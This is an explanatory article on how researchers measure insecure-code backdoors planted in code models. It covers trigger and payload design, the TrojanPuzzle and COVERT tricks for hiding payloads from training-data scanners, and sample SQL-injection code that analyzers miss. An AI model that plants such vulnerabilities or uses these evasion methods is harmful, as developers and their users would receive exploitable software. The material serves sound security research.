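# Static analyzers and test suites as judges of insecure-code backdoors

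## Insecure-code backdoors and the tools that judge their output

A code model is a large language model that people use to write software. It may complete the function a developer is typing, answer requests in a chat window or edit a whole project as an agent. An insecure-code backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in such a model. The model writes ordinary code on most inputs, but when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger, it writes code with a security weakness, the payload. Security researchers build backdoored models to learn how well the attack works and which defences remove it. They usually summarise the results as the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered outputs that contain the payload.

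To measure the attack success rate, researchers have to classify every generated program as vulnerable or not vulnerable. There may be thousands of programs, so they use a text search, a code analyzer, a set of tests or another language model to do it. Software testers call any such procedure an oracle. Every oracle in use misclassifies some programs, and these errors carry over into the attack success rate.

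### How a backdoor gets into a code model

A code model writes a program one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one. A single prompt can therefore yield many programs that do the same job but differ in correctness, style and security (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026, *SPLASH*). The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of public text and code, then fine-tune it with a shorter round of training on chosen examples.

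The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly as an adversarial attack during the training of a machine-learning system. It separates availability poisoning, which makes the model worse at everything, from backdoor poisoning, which changes its behaviour on a small set of target inputs. Availability poisoning shows up in ordinary quality measurements, but a backdoor may not, because the model performs normally on inputs without the trigger.

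Some attackers plant files in public code and wait for a developer to collect them as training data, while others fine-tune an open model and publish the altered copy. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) studies the second kind of attacker, whose fine-tuning data contain vulnerable completions for prompts with the trigger and secure completions for prompts without it. The secure examples matter because a model trained only on vulnerable completions could learn to write vulnerable code even without the trigger, which the first routine check would expose.

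The trigger is often a fixed phrase, but Tran and colleagues use the formatting style of the code already in the prompt, such as the layout an automatic formatter produces. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no trigger in the prompt, because the backdoor responds to tiny rounding differences between the kinds of hardware the model runs on.

### Why a vulnerability is harder to count than a phrase

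A text search can detect a backdoor's payload if it is a fixed sentence, and random gibberish is nearly as easy to detect. Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, chose gibberish as the payload for a large poisoning experiment partly because it gives a clear, measurable objective. The researchers could score it by how improbable each output token was.

Vulnerable code has no such signature. Security engineers classify weaknesses with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list on which SQL injection is CWE-89. Each number refers to a kind of mistake, and programs can make the same mistake with different libraries, variable names and arrangements of lines. Some weaknesses are missing steps. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a program that hashes a password without adding a random salt, in which every line is harmless by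 itself.

Clean models also write vulnerable code, because they learned from public code that contains plenty of vulnerabilities. A vulnerable program written in response to a prompt with a trigger is therefore weak evidence that the trigger caused the vulnerability.

Tran and colleagues put the measurement in a form that most of the field shares. They assume a detector *d* that takes a program and a target weakness and returns 1 if the program has the weakness and 0 if it does not. Over *n* prompts with the trigger, if the detector returns 1 for *n_v* of the outputs, then

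attack success rate = (*n_v* / *n*) × 100.

Their attacker wants *d* to return 1 with high probability when the trigger is present and 0 with high probability when it is absent. The attack success rate measures only the first probability, so a model that wrote injectable queries on every prompt would score 100% despite having no backdoor in any useful sense.

An attack success rate therefore needs to be compared with a baseline rate, the share of outputs that the same oracle counts as vulnerable when there is no trigger or no backdoor. Running the backdoored model on prompts without the trigger shows whether the trigger makes a difference. Running the original model on prompts with the trigger shows whether the backdoor training makes a difference, because some prompts lead any model to write careless code. An attack success rate of 60% is striking if the baselines are 5%, but not if they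 are 50%. Tran and colleagues report both baselines alongside their attack success rates.

All of these figures are counts of the detector's outputs. The detector *d* is given in the formal definitions, but in an experiment it is a particular tool with settings that somebody chose.

### One function, seven oracles

Suppose the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the id and email address of every user with a given name, and the model writes this:

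```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The function pastes `name` straight into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. This works for the name `alice`, but it also allows an attack called SQL injection. If someone enters `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the `x` ends the text early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. The condition is then true for every row, so that person receives the details of all users.

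A **pattern match** is a search over the raw text. A researcher might search for any line containing `execute(`, the word `SELECT` and a plus sign. The function above contains such a line, so the oracle counts it as vulnerable. The search compares only characters and doesn't analyze the Python, so it is fast and fully repeatable. It works well when the attacker's payload is one particular string.

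Static analyzers also work without running the program, but they parse it first. Simpler ones then apply syntax rules. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bandit builds a syntax tree of a Python program (its grammatical structure, with each call and expression as a node) and runs checks on the tree, while Semgrep applies declarative rules that follow the syntax of the source code. Bandit's rule *B608* looks for strings that resemble SQL and are built by an operation such as joining with a plus sign or filling in a placeholder. It assigns low confidence to such a string on its own and medium confidence when the string is inside a call to `execute`, so the function above gets a medium-confidence alert. The documentation describes no check of where the inserted value comes from.

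Data-flow analysis does that check, and studies in this literature usually use CodeQL for it. CodeQL's *About data flow analysis* contrasts the syntax tree with a data-flow graph, whose edges show how values move through a program as it runs. A security query on this graph names sources, where untrusted data enters; sinks, where such data would do harm; and optionally barriers, which stop the flow. The analyzer raises an alert if it finds a path from a source to a sink. Plain data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so it would stop where `name` is joined to other text. Taint tracking also follows values derived from untrusted ones, so it treats the joined string as untrusted too.

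Yet CodeQL's standard check would probably report nothing on the three lines above. CodeQL's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* flags queries that contain user-provided data, and the predefined source described in CodeQL's *Analyzing data flow in Python* is remote network input. The function alone has a parameter called `name` but no network input. If the file also contains a web page handler that takes a name from a visitor's request and passes it to `find_user`, CodeQL finds a path from source to sink and raises an alert. The result for the same generated lines therefore depends on the code around them. Tran and colleagues merge each completion with its prompt before running CodeQL, so the analyzer has that context whenever the prompt includes it.

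A **functional test** runs the program on ordinary input. The tester fills a small database with Alice and Bob, calls `find_user(cursor, "alice")` and checks that Alice's row comes back. The function passes, which is the correct result but has no bearing on security. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes this separation explicit by giving each task a secure reference solution and at least one insecure one, all of which must pass the functional tests. In backdoor research, functional tests are used to show whether a developer would plausibly keep the payload.

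An **exploit test** runs the program on hostile input and checks whether harm results. Here it would call the function with `x' OR '1'='1`. No user has that name, so a secure function would return an empty list, but this one returns Alice and Bob, and the test records a vulnerability. The kind of harm to check for depends on the weakness. Peng and colleagues check data integrity for SQL injection, running time for inputs meant to stall a program, and invalid memory access for C programs. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a vulnerability because the harm has actually happened, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the code is secure, since the test tries only the attacks its writer thought of. Someone must also write a new test for each task.

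A language model can also serve as the judge. The researcher gives it the program, often with the task, and asks whether the code is vulnerable. The model would very likely flag this program, since pasted-together SQL is a textbook flaw. The result depends on how the question is worded. Lunghi and colleagues tell their judge to call a program secure if it has no vulnerability that an attacker can exploit in the context of the task, which is a narrower question than whether the code follows good practice. Comments in the code can also affect the result. Rahman and colleagues blank out all comments before their auditing model reads a program, so that it cannot mistake a remark such as "prevent path traversal" for actual protection.

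Human review is slow and usually covers only a sample. A reviewer would recognise the injection at once, then might ask who calls the function. If only the program's own code supplies the name, a lenient reviewer could let it pass, while a strict one would still mark it as vulnerable because a web page might call the function later. Studies that rely on human labels therefore often have two people judge the same programs independently, as Lunghi and colleagues did to check their language-model judge.

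### Three variants that separate the oracles

On the original function most of these oracles agree. Small changes pull them apart. The following version is secure:

```python
TABLE = "users"

def find_user(cursor, name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT id, email FROM " + TABLE + " WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The name is now passed separately from the command, as a query parameter, and the database treats it purely as data. The plus signs insert only a constant that no visitor can change. B608 still raises an alert because an SQL-like string is used in string building inside `execute`, and the text search flags the code for much the same reason. CodeQL reports nothing because it finds no untrusted path into the command.

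The next version is as vulnerable as the original, with the command built in steps:

```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users"
    condition = " WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    query = query + condition
    cursor.execute(query)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

No single line now has all the features the text search requires. B608 also misses the flaw, because the string that looks like SQL is not joined to anything on its own line, and the string joined to `name` does not look like a complete SQL statement. Taint tracking still connects `name` to `execute` through the two intermediate variables.

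Such misses have occurred in practice. Before a fix submitted by the contributor kfrydel (2022), Bandit checked Python's f-strings (strings with variables written inside them) piece by piece. In `f"SELECT {column_name} FROM foo WHERE id = 1"`, it tested `SELECT` and the text after the variable separately. Neither piece matched its SQL pattern, so it reported nothing. Confidence thresholds can also hide flaws. Lunghi and colleagues count only Bandit alerts of medium confidence or higher, a common way to reduce false alarms. Storing the original joined string in a variable before passing it to `execute` would lower the alert's confidence to low, so it would not be counted, although the flaw is unchanged.

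CodeQL's documentation lists gaps in data-flow analysis too, including library functions whose source code is unavailable and behaviour that is determined only at run time. Peng and colleagues also show that a CodeQL rule for checking web addresses, which looks for particular unsafe methods, misses slightly different insecure programs and flags a secure one.

The last variant is the original with one closing parenthesis missing:

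```python
def find_user(cursor, name):
    cursor.execute("SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

Valid output is code that parses and, where the language requires it, compiles. Python cannot parse this code, so it is not valid. An analyzer that needs a syntax tree raises no alert, and the exploit test cannot run, so no harm occurs. A carelessly written script would record both outcomes as "not vulnerable", even though the injection is visible in the text.

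The table below gives the expected answers, assuming a web page handler elsewhere in the file passes visitors' input to the function.

| Oracle | Original | Constant table name | Query built in steps | Missing parenthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern match | vulnerable | vulnerable (wrong) | no match (wrong) | vulnerable |
| Syntax rule (B608) | vulnerable | vulnerable (wrong) | no alert (wrong) | no alert |
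| Data flow (CodeQL) | vulnerable | no alert | vulnerable | no alert |
| Functional test | works | works | works | fails |
| Exploit test | exploited | not exploited | exploited | cannot run |
| Language-model judge | probably vulnerable | probably secure | probably vulnerable | depends on the question |
| Human review | vulnerable | secure | vulnerable | depends on the instructions |

Researchers have no agreed way to score the program in the missing-parenthesis column. A researcher studying whether the trigger changed the kind of code the model generates may reasonably count it as a success for the attacker. A researcher measuring how much usable vulnerable code reaches developers should not. Researchers can also drop such programs from the total, which gives a higher success rate than counting them as failures, provided at least one of the remaining programs is vulnerable.

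### Recall, false alarm rate and precision

Three measures describe how often an oracle errs, and all of them come from one table. Take 1,000 programs (the numbers are invented) of which 400 are truly vulnerable and 600 truly secure, and suppose a static analyzer gives these results:

| | Truly vulnerable | Truly secure |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer flags it | 360 | 90 |
| Analyzer does not flag it | 40 | 510 |

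Recall is the share of truly vulnerable programs that the oracle flags, which here is 360 of 400, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of truly secure programs that it flags, which is 90 of 600, or 15%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are truly vulnerable, which is 360 of 450, or 80%.

If these 1,000 programs were the outputs for triggered prompts, the researcher would report an attack success rate of 45%, since the analyzer flagged 450 of them. The true rate is 40%. The reported rate is too high because the analyzer raised 90 false alarms and missed only 40 insecure programs. In general, the gap between the observed and true rates depends on both recall and the false alarm rate.

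An analyzer's precision depends on how common vulnerable programs are in the code it checks. If the same analyzer, still with 90% recall and a 15% false alarm rate, checks 1,000 outputs for prompts without the trigger, of which only 100 are vulnerable, it flags 90 vulnerable programs and 135 secure ones. Its precision falls to 40%. A precision figure from a collection full of vulnerable code is therefore a poor guide to what share of alerts are genuine in a baseline measurement.

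Recall and the false alarm rate depend on the kind of code, though not on that mix. Tran and colleagues use CodeQL both to select the vulnerable programs that train their backdoor and to score the model's output. They argue that using one tool throughout avoids bias between tools. But the model then learns from forms of the weakness that CodeQL can detect, so CodeQL's recall may well be higher on the model's output than on vulnerable code from elsewhere. An attacker who selected programs that CodeQL misses would lower its recall.

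It is harder to establish which programs are "truly" vulnerable, as the table's columns require. Lunghi and colleagues define recall and precision in the same way and compute them for programs that work. They take the ground truth from each benchmark's own oracle, which is a set of security tests for one benchmark, live exploits against a running server for another, and a language-model judge for a third. These oracles can also err. If exploit tests are used to fill the "truly secure" column and they miss a real flaw that the analyzer catches, the analyzer's correct alert counts as a false alarm in the table.

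## Poisoned autocompletion in 2020, checked one token at a time

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues attacked autocompletion, the editor feature that offers a short list of ways to continue a line of code. They chose payloads that a model can write in only one way, each a single option on such a list, so they could measure the attack by looking up one probability. This avoided a problem with payloads such as SQL injection, which can take so many forms that a simple oracle will miss some.

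### Three insecure options

The AES cipher encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and a programmer who uses it must choose a mode, which determines how the cipher handles longer messages. The payload here is ECB mode, which encrypts every block independently. Identical blocks of text produce identical blocks of ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can see where a message repeats. PyCryptodome's *Classic modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers*, a manual page for the well-known Python encryption library, warns against using ECB at all.

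For encrypted network connections, the payload is SSLv3, an obsolete protocol version that lets someone in the middle of a connection steal login details. A Python programmer selects it by writing `ssl.PROTOCOL_SSLv3`. The most common choice, `ssl.PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, excludes both SSLv2 and SSLv3 despite its name, and it looks so similar that a developer could easily accept the wrong one.

The remaining payload is a low iteration count for password-based encryption. Programs often turn a password into an encryption key by hashing it many times, because each repetition slows down an attacker who is guessing passwords. Schuster and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 1,000 iterations. The payload is far lower, and their conference slides show it as 1.

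The researchers tested two completion systems, both trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories from GitHub. GPT-2 is a general language model that reads code as plain text, including comments. Pythia is a smaller network that reads a program's syntax tree and predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot, as in `AES.MODE_CBC`. Pythia cannot suggest an iteration count, so they tested that payload only on GPT-2.

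### How the poisoned files work

For most of the attacks, the researchers inserted a line ending in the insecure option into each of 800 ordinary code files. Model poisoning here means fine-tuning a finished model on these files, and data poisoning means planting them in public code that someone else will train on.

An untargeted attack is meant to produce the payload wherever a developer makes the relevant choice, such as selecting an encryption mode, while a targeted attack is meant to produce it only in one victim's code. For the targeted attack, the researchers searched the victim's repository for text that is rare elsewhere, such as an author line or the name of an internal module. They added this text to the files with the insecure option and made copies without the text that end in a secure option. The model learns to suggest the insecure ECB mode when the victim's text is present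 and a safer mode when it is absent.

Schuster and colleagues write in their slides that these attacks are not backdoors, because the attacker never has to alter the code the victim types. The targeted attack does count as a backdoor under NIST's broader definition, with the victim's own text as the trigger.

### The measure

Suppose a developer has typed `AES.new(key, AES.` and pauses. Some of the model's probability goes to tokens that make no sense there. A static analysis library called astroid then works out what kind of object stands before the dot, and the researchers discard every candidate that is not an attribute of that object. They rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. For an insecure option *b*, the result is

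confidence(*b*) = *p*(*b*) / (sum of *p*(*a*) over all permitted options *a*).

The static analyzer in this procedure makes no judgement about security. It only shortens the list, as a real code editor would.

The rescaling can make a large difference. Suppose a model gives ECB a raw probability of 2%, gives CBC, a more secure mode, 3%, and spreads the other 95% over tokens that are not AES attributes. The rescaled confidence in ECB would be 40%. That is the right figure for an editor that shows only permitted options, but it would overstate how often the model writes ECB when it generates text freely.

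Schuster and colleagues report the average confidence in the insecure option, the share of files where that option ranks first (top-1), and the share where it ranks in the top five (top-5). Top-1 is the closest of the three to an attack success rate for an editor that inserts its highest-ranked suggestion. If the editor instead drew one option at random according to the rescaled probabilities, the expected attack success rate would equal the average confidence.

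### Three repositories

The case studies use targeted model poisoning on GPT-2 and real lines from three projects. The module for encrypted communication in basicRAT, a remote-control tool written for research, contains this line:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
```

Before the attack, the model's confidence at the token that selects the AES mode was 91.7% for CBC and 3.8% for ECB. Afterwards it was 100.0% for ECB. (The paper's summary table gives 2.4% for ECB before the attack, a minor discrepancy.) The text that identified the victim was only an encoding declaration followed by two line breaks and an empty comment. The researchers estimate that, outside basicRAT, about two files per 100,000 repositories both contain this pattern and select an AES mode.

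The result was nearly the same in NetEase, a music downloader, where confidence in ECB rose from 3.8% to 100.0%. In Remi, a library for building web interfaces, confidence in SSLv3 rose from 6.0% to 98.2%. The clean model's first suggestion in Remi was `CERT_REQUIRED`, at 35.9%. That is an attribute of the `ssl` module but not a protocol version, so the type filter, which removes impossible completions, still allows some that make no sense.

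The researchers scored only the first choice in each file, because the model tends to repeat the developer's earlier choices. They also checked files outside the targeted repositories, where average confidence in the insecure option fell after the attack (from 12.4% to 0.7% in the Remi case). They had only four such files for each kind of choice, so the case studies provide little evidence of how reliably the attack stays confined to its victim.

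### Results over more files

To test more cases, the researchers inserted lines containing the relevant choice at random places in existing files. They used 1,500 files for the untargeted attacks and files from ten repositories for the targeted ones, and dropped any file that no longer parsed. The table shows the percentage of files in which the insecure option ranked first, before and after the attack. The first three columns of results are for model poisoning.

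| System and payload | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, victim's files | Targeted attack, other files | Untargeted data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 73.6 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 100.0 |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.2 → 93.0 | 3.4 → 69.6 | 3.0 → 0.8 | 2.2 → 90.5 |
| GPT-2, iteration count | 0.6 → 100.0 | 0.8 → 71.5 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 77.4 |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 27.3 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
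| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0 → 92.7 | 0.0 → 58.2 | 0.0 → 3.3 | 0.0 → 39.5 |

Most of these increases are far too large to be noise, and the baselines are close to zero. The targeted attacks were weaker than in the case studies. Under model poisoning they were still largely confined to the victims' files, but under data poisoning they also affected other files. With data poisoning, GPT-2 ranked ECB first in 49.5% of the victims' files and 22.0% of other files, so the first figure alone would make the attack look more selective than it was.

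The choice of measure also matters. The clean GPT-2 model already had ECB among its first five suggestions in every file, so a top-5 rate of 100% after poisoning is not evidence of an attack. For Pythia, the untargeted model-poisoning attack raised the top-5 rate for ECB from 72.8% to 100% but barely changed the top-1 rate, so it succeeded only if the attacker doesn't need ECB to come first. For the iteration count under data poisoning, the payload ranked first in 77.4% of files but had an average confidence of only 24.5%. The permitted options were all the numbers in the vocabulary, and with so many, one can rank first with a modest share of the probability. An editor that inserts the top suggestion would insert this payload about three times as often as one that samples.

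### Why the match rarely errs

This oracle is a nearly perfect test of whether the model suggested the payload. The researchers know exactly which position to examine because they either found the line or inserted it. The payload cannot be spread over several lines or hidden behind a different variable name, as the SQL injection could. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so the result does not depend on random sampling. The model supplies only one token in an otherwise fixed line, which also avoids the problem of code that does not parse.

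The researchers could not always tell which encryption module a line referred to, so in the large experiment they treated every such module as AES. For SSL, they assumed the programmer had imported the module under its usual name, which was true in about 95% of cases in their training code. These assumptions make the simulated editor somewhat simpler than a real one, but they do not cause the oracle to confuse ECB with CBC.

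The match is less reliable as a test of whether a suggestion is insecure, because it counts only the attacker's chosen option. It misses other insecure suggestions, such as SSLv2 when the payload is SSLv3, or an iteration count of 10 when the payload is 1. The near-zero baselines therefore show that the clean models rarely put these options first, but their first suggestions could still have been insecure.

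### From a suggestion to a vulnerable program

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, crediting an anonymous reviewer, that two of the three case-study projects misused cryptography before the model was attacked. basicRAT decrypts messages without first checking that they are genuine, and it drops the connection when the padding at the end of a message is wrong. An attacker who sends altered messages and watches for dropped connections might recover parts of the text, although basicRAT limits the damage by changing its key on every connection. NetEase uses CBC with a fixed initialization vector, a value that should be unpredictable, and this can reveal the original text. The token match still classifies both programs as secure before the attack because it checks only the encryption mode.

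Token matching can also overstate the attacker's success. The basicRAT line passes a third argument, `iv`, but ECB uses no initialization vector, and PyCryptodome documents the ECB constructor with only a key and a mode. A developer who accepted ECB and then typed `iv` would probably get an error at runtime. The completion would be counted as a success for the attacker, although the program would fail a functional test. Even working code with the payload is not always exploitable. For instance, SSLv3 does harm only if the computer at the other end still accepts it.

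The developer also has to accept the suggestion. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh et al. (2023) gave 30 professional developers tasks that included encrypting social security numbers. Ten used a poisoned completion tool, ten used a poisoned tool that generates whole snippets from a description, and ten had no AI tool. The poisoned model suggested both ECB mode and a hard-coded encryption key. ECB appeared in three of the ten programs from the completion group, eight of the ten from the snippet group, and one of the nine that developers finished without an AI tool.

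Some developers in the completion group never triggered the attack because they pasted code from the web, and others ignored the suggestion because they already knew what they wanted to type. One developer had chosen CBC, ran into an unrelated error and accepted ECB while trying to fix it. The groups are small, but the results suggest that an attack with a 100% top-1 rate can still produce a much lower rate of ECB in finished code.

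Checking only the mode can miss many insecure programs. Seven developers in the completion group chose a secure mode, but five of them still used a constant key. A token match on the mode would flag 30% of the group's programs as insecure, whereas Oh and colleagues, who reviewed the code by hand for both flaws, found at least one in 80%. The 80% figure is a better estimate of how many programs were insecure, but it would exaggerate the effect of the attack because only four of the eight constant keys came from the poisoned suggestion.

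### Closed choices in later work

Some researchers still use multiple-choice questions alongside freely written code. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that poisons a model through user feedback so that it prefers an insecure way of fetching data from the web. In its tests, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-answer questions and wrote it in 60% of open-ended solutions. Random guessing would give 50% on the two-answer questions, so the 53% means little without the rate before poisoning.

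Researchers have since tested the 2020 attack on open-ended output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) calls it SIMPLE and includes it among the attacks used to test a method for tracing bad completions back to poisoned training files. The paper defines the attack success rate as the share of target prompts for which the model generates the code the attacker wanted. The payloads involve calls to web and network libraries, so the oracle has to detect a piece of code instead of comparing one token. Researchers had already done this for the TrojanPuzzle attack, checking its success by searching the model's suggestions for the planted weakness.

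## TrojanPuzzle, checked by searching suggestions for the planted weakness

The 2020 attack controlled one token at a known position, so researchers could score it by looking up that token's probability. In *TROJANPUZZLE*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) planted payloads of several tokens, such as a call to an unsafe function, and let the model write its suggestions freely, so they had to search each suggestion for the payload. Their January 2024 revision added a larger evaluation and a measure called attack@k.

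### What the attack aims at

People who collect training code can scan it with a static analyzer and discard files with known weaknesses. Such a scan can catch SIMPLE, the attack of Schuster and colleagues, because its insecure code appears as ordinary code in the planted files. Semgrep's public collection already had a rule for one of the payloads. COVERT, the first of the two new attacks, hides the insecure code in documentation text, which analyzers usually ignore. TROJANPUZZLE is designed to make the model write a payload that no planted file contains in full. The model takes the missing word from the trigger, so searching the planted files for the complete payload would find nothing.

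The model's output is easier to search than the training data because the payload appears whole and in working code when any of the three attacks succeeds. The same search can therefore score all three. The success rate for TROJANPUZZLE, however, assumes that the developer's prompt contains the missing word. The researchers put it there themselves and don't establish how an attacker would do so.

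The revised evaluation covers four weaknesses, each with one planted form:

| Weakness | Secure code | Planted form | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | `render_template(...)` | `jinja2.Template(...).render(...)` | a visitor's text runs as code in other visitors' browsers |
| CWE-22, path traversal | `send_from_directory(...)` | `send_file(...)` | a visitor downloads private files from the server |
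| CWE-502, unsafe deserialization | `yaml.safe_load(...)` | `yaml.load(...)` with `yaml.Loader` | a crafted file runs commands when the program reads it |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | `%s` as a query placeholder | `'%s'`, the placeholder in quotation marks | a visitor's text becomes part of a database command |

### The same prompts with and without the trigger

For each weakness, the researchers set aside 40 real Python files that contained the secure code. They cut each file off just before that code, so that the model had to supply it. They used each shortened file as a clean prompt and made a triggered version by adding the trigger at the start of the unfinished function.

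TrojanPuzzle attacked CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce. In the revision, each model generated 50 suggestions per prompt at each of three temperatures. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, so a higher temperature gives more varied suggestions. This produced 2,000 suggestions to triggered prompts per weakness at each temperature. The 2023 version used ten suggestions per prompt and covered only the first three weaknesses in the table.

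### How attack@k grows with k

Attack@k is the chance that at least one of the first *k* suggestions for a triggered prompt contains the payload. If every suggestion contains it with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, then

attack@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model writes the payload in 5% of its suggestions, its attack@1 is 5%, its attack@10 is about 40% and its attack@50 is about 92%. Attack@1 applies to a developer who looks at a single suggestion, and attack@10 to one who reads ten, who must still choose the insecure one for the attack to succeed.

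Some prompts are much easier to attack than others, so the suggestions do not behave like independent draws with one fixed probability. In the 2023 version, Aghakhani and colleagues report 400 suggestions for the path traversal payload from a small model after three epochs of SIMPLE poisoning (an epoch is one pass through the training files). At the middle temperature, 123 of the 400 contained the payload, or 30.75%. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce the payload, about 39 of the 40 prompts would have produced it at least once, but only 20 did. An attack@10 near 40% could therefore come from a model that inserts the payload occasionally on every prompt, or from one that inserts it nearly always on 40% of prompts and never on the rest. A developer who sees one suggestion at a time is about eight times as likely to be shown the payload by the second model.

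The revision reports the highest result among the three temperatures. In the 2023 counts, after one epoch of TROJANPUZZLE poisoning, the same model produced at least one path traversal payload in ten suggestions for 3 prompts (7.5%) at a temperature of 0.2, 7 at 0.6 and 10 (25%) at 1.0. The attacker doesn't choose the temperature that the developer's editor uses. Taking the highest of three uncertain measurements also tends to raise the figure by chance, so it should be compared only with a baseline chosen the same way.

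### Attack success and the rate without the trigger

Averaged over epochs, attack@10 in the revision was 41.88% for SIMPLE, 41.25% for COVERT and 20.42% for TROJANPUZZLE. These percentages match 201, 198 and 98 successes in 480 trials, the total that 40 prompts for each of four weaknesses over three epochs would give. SIMPLE and COVERT succeeded about equally often, and TROJANPUZZLE about half as often.

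The unpoisoned model also wrote one of the payloads, the one for path traversal, on one of 40 prompts (2.5%) at *k* = 1 and five (12.5%) at *k* = 10. Because the baseline also rises with *k*, comparing an attack@10 figure with a baseline for single suggestions would exaggerate the effect of the poisoning. In the 2023 version, the unpoisoned models never wrote any of the three payloads, so a baseline of zero in one evaluation may not hold in the next.

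The baseline is likely to be above zero for path traversal, because a clean model was also trained on plenty of code that calls `send_file`, some of it harmless. `send_file` is an ordinary function of Flask, a popular Python web framework. The researchers found the path traversal payload 504 times in the 18,310 public repositories they had collected, compared with 87 times for the deserialization payload and seven times for the cross-site scripting payload.

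The 2023 version also counts the payloads that the poisoned models wrote for clean prompts. These are the path traversal results after three epochs at the middle temperature:

| Attack | Suggestions with payload, triggered | Suggestions with payload, clean | Prompts with at least one, triggered | Prompts with at least one, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 30.75% | 17.75% | 50% | 45% |
| COVERT | 22.5% | 8.5% | 45% | 30% |
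| TROJANPUZZLE | 21.5% | 0.75% | 47.5% | 7.5% |

The three attacks look alike when measured by the share of triggered prompts with at least one payload. With 40 prompts, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and 20 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 35% and 65%. The attacks differ on clean prompts. SIMPLE produced its payload on nearly as many prompts without the trigger as with it, so a developer who never typed the trigger would probably have seen the vulnerability too. TROJANPUZZLE was far more selective. Counting prompts instead of suggestions also hides some of SIMPLE's selectivity, because a prompt counts the same whether one of its ten suggestions contains the payload or all of them do.

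An average over epochs can hide even larger changes. With the deserialization payload, SIMPLE succeeded on 18 of the 40 triggered prompts (45%) after both two and three epochs, while its successes on clean prompts fell from 16 to zero. The model went from writing the payload almost regardless of the trigger to writing it only with the trigger. After two epochs, it had written slightly more payloads for clean prompts (77 of 400 suggestions) than for triggered ones (70).

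### Only the planted form counts

Aghakhani and colleagues count a suggestion as a success only if it contains the weakness in the form that the attack planted. The SQL injection payload shows what this includes and leaves out. A secure query might look like this:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

The database driver, the library that sends the query, replaces `%s` with the value of `name` and adds the quotation marks itself. In the planted form, the query has its own quotation marks around the placeholder:

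```python
cursor.execute("SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '%s'", (name,))
```

Some drivers, including the common PostgreSQL driver psycopg2, insert the visitor's text into the query before sending it. Because the text then has two pairs of quotation marks around it, the first two marks form an empty string, and the database reads the visitor's text as part of the command. A reviewer could easily overlook this, because the code still passes the value separately from the query, as security guides recommend.

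The function from the first section, which joins `name` to the query with plus signs, is just as open to SQL injection, but it would not count under the planted-form rule. A suggestion that builds the query with an f-string would not count either, and neither would one that avoids SQL injection but prints every user's password to a log file.

This strictness helps in judging whether the poisoning worked. Code models make many security mistakes even without poisoning, and the rule keeps nearly all of them out of the score. An unusual payload such as the quoted placeholder is also unlikely to appear by accident, so finding it many times is strong evidence that the model learned it from the planted files. But the score underestimates how much insecure code the developer receives whenever the model makes other mistakes. Poisoning could also make a model more likely to write insecure queries in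 general, and the rule would count only those that reproduce the original mistake.

The planted form can also appear in code that nobody can exploit. `send_file("static/logo.png")` always sends the same picture, and `yaml.load` does no harm if the program reads only files that its owner wrote. The TrojanPuzzle paper describes the cross-site scripting payload as dangerous if a user can control the input. The prompts come from real programs in which a developer had chosen the safer function, so many of these programs plausibly handle untrusted input, but a text search does not confirm this.

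Like the ECB completion in basicRAT, the quoted placeholder can count as a success even though it breaks the program. For the name `alice`, psycopg2 would produce `name = ''alice''`, and PostgreSQL would reject the query with a syntax error. A developer who tried the program once would probably notice the problem.

### Counting every instance of the weakness

Tran and colleagues instead count any form of the target weakness, recording a success whenever CodeQL reports the target CWE in the completed program. Baselines matter more under this rule, as their path traversal results show. On prompts built from generated code, the backdoored model's output was vulnerable in 87.6% of cases with the trigger and 12.8% without it. The original model's output was vulnerable in 15.7% of cases with the trigger and 29.3% without it.

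The original model therefore already wrote a good deal of vulnerable code before any attack. On prompts without the trigger, the backdoored model wrote less vulnerable code than the original, plausibly because its training data paired such prompts with secure code. Searching for one planted form could not reveal this improvement if the original model's mistakes took other forms. On real programs related to path traversal, all the baselines were much lower. The backdoored model scored 64.8% with the trigger and 5.4% without it, while the original scored 3.5% with it and 5.2% without it.

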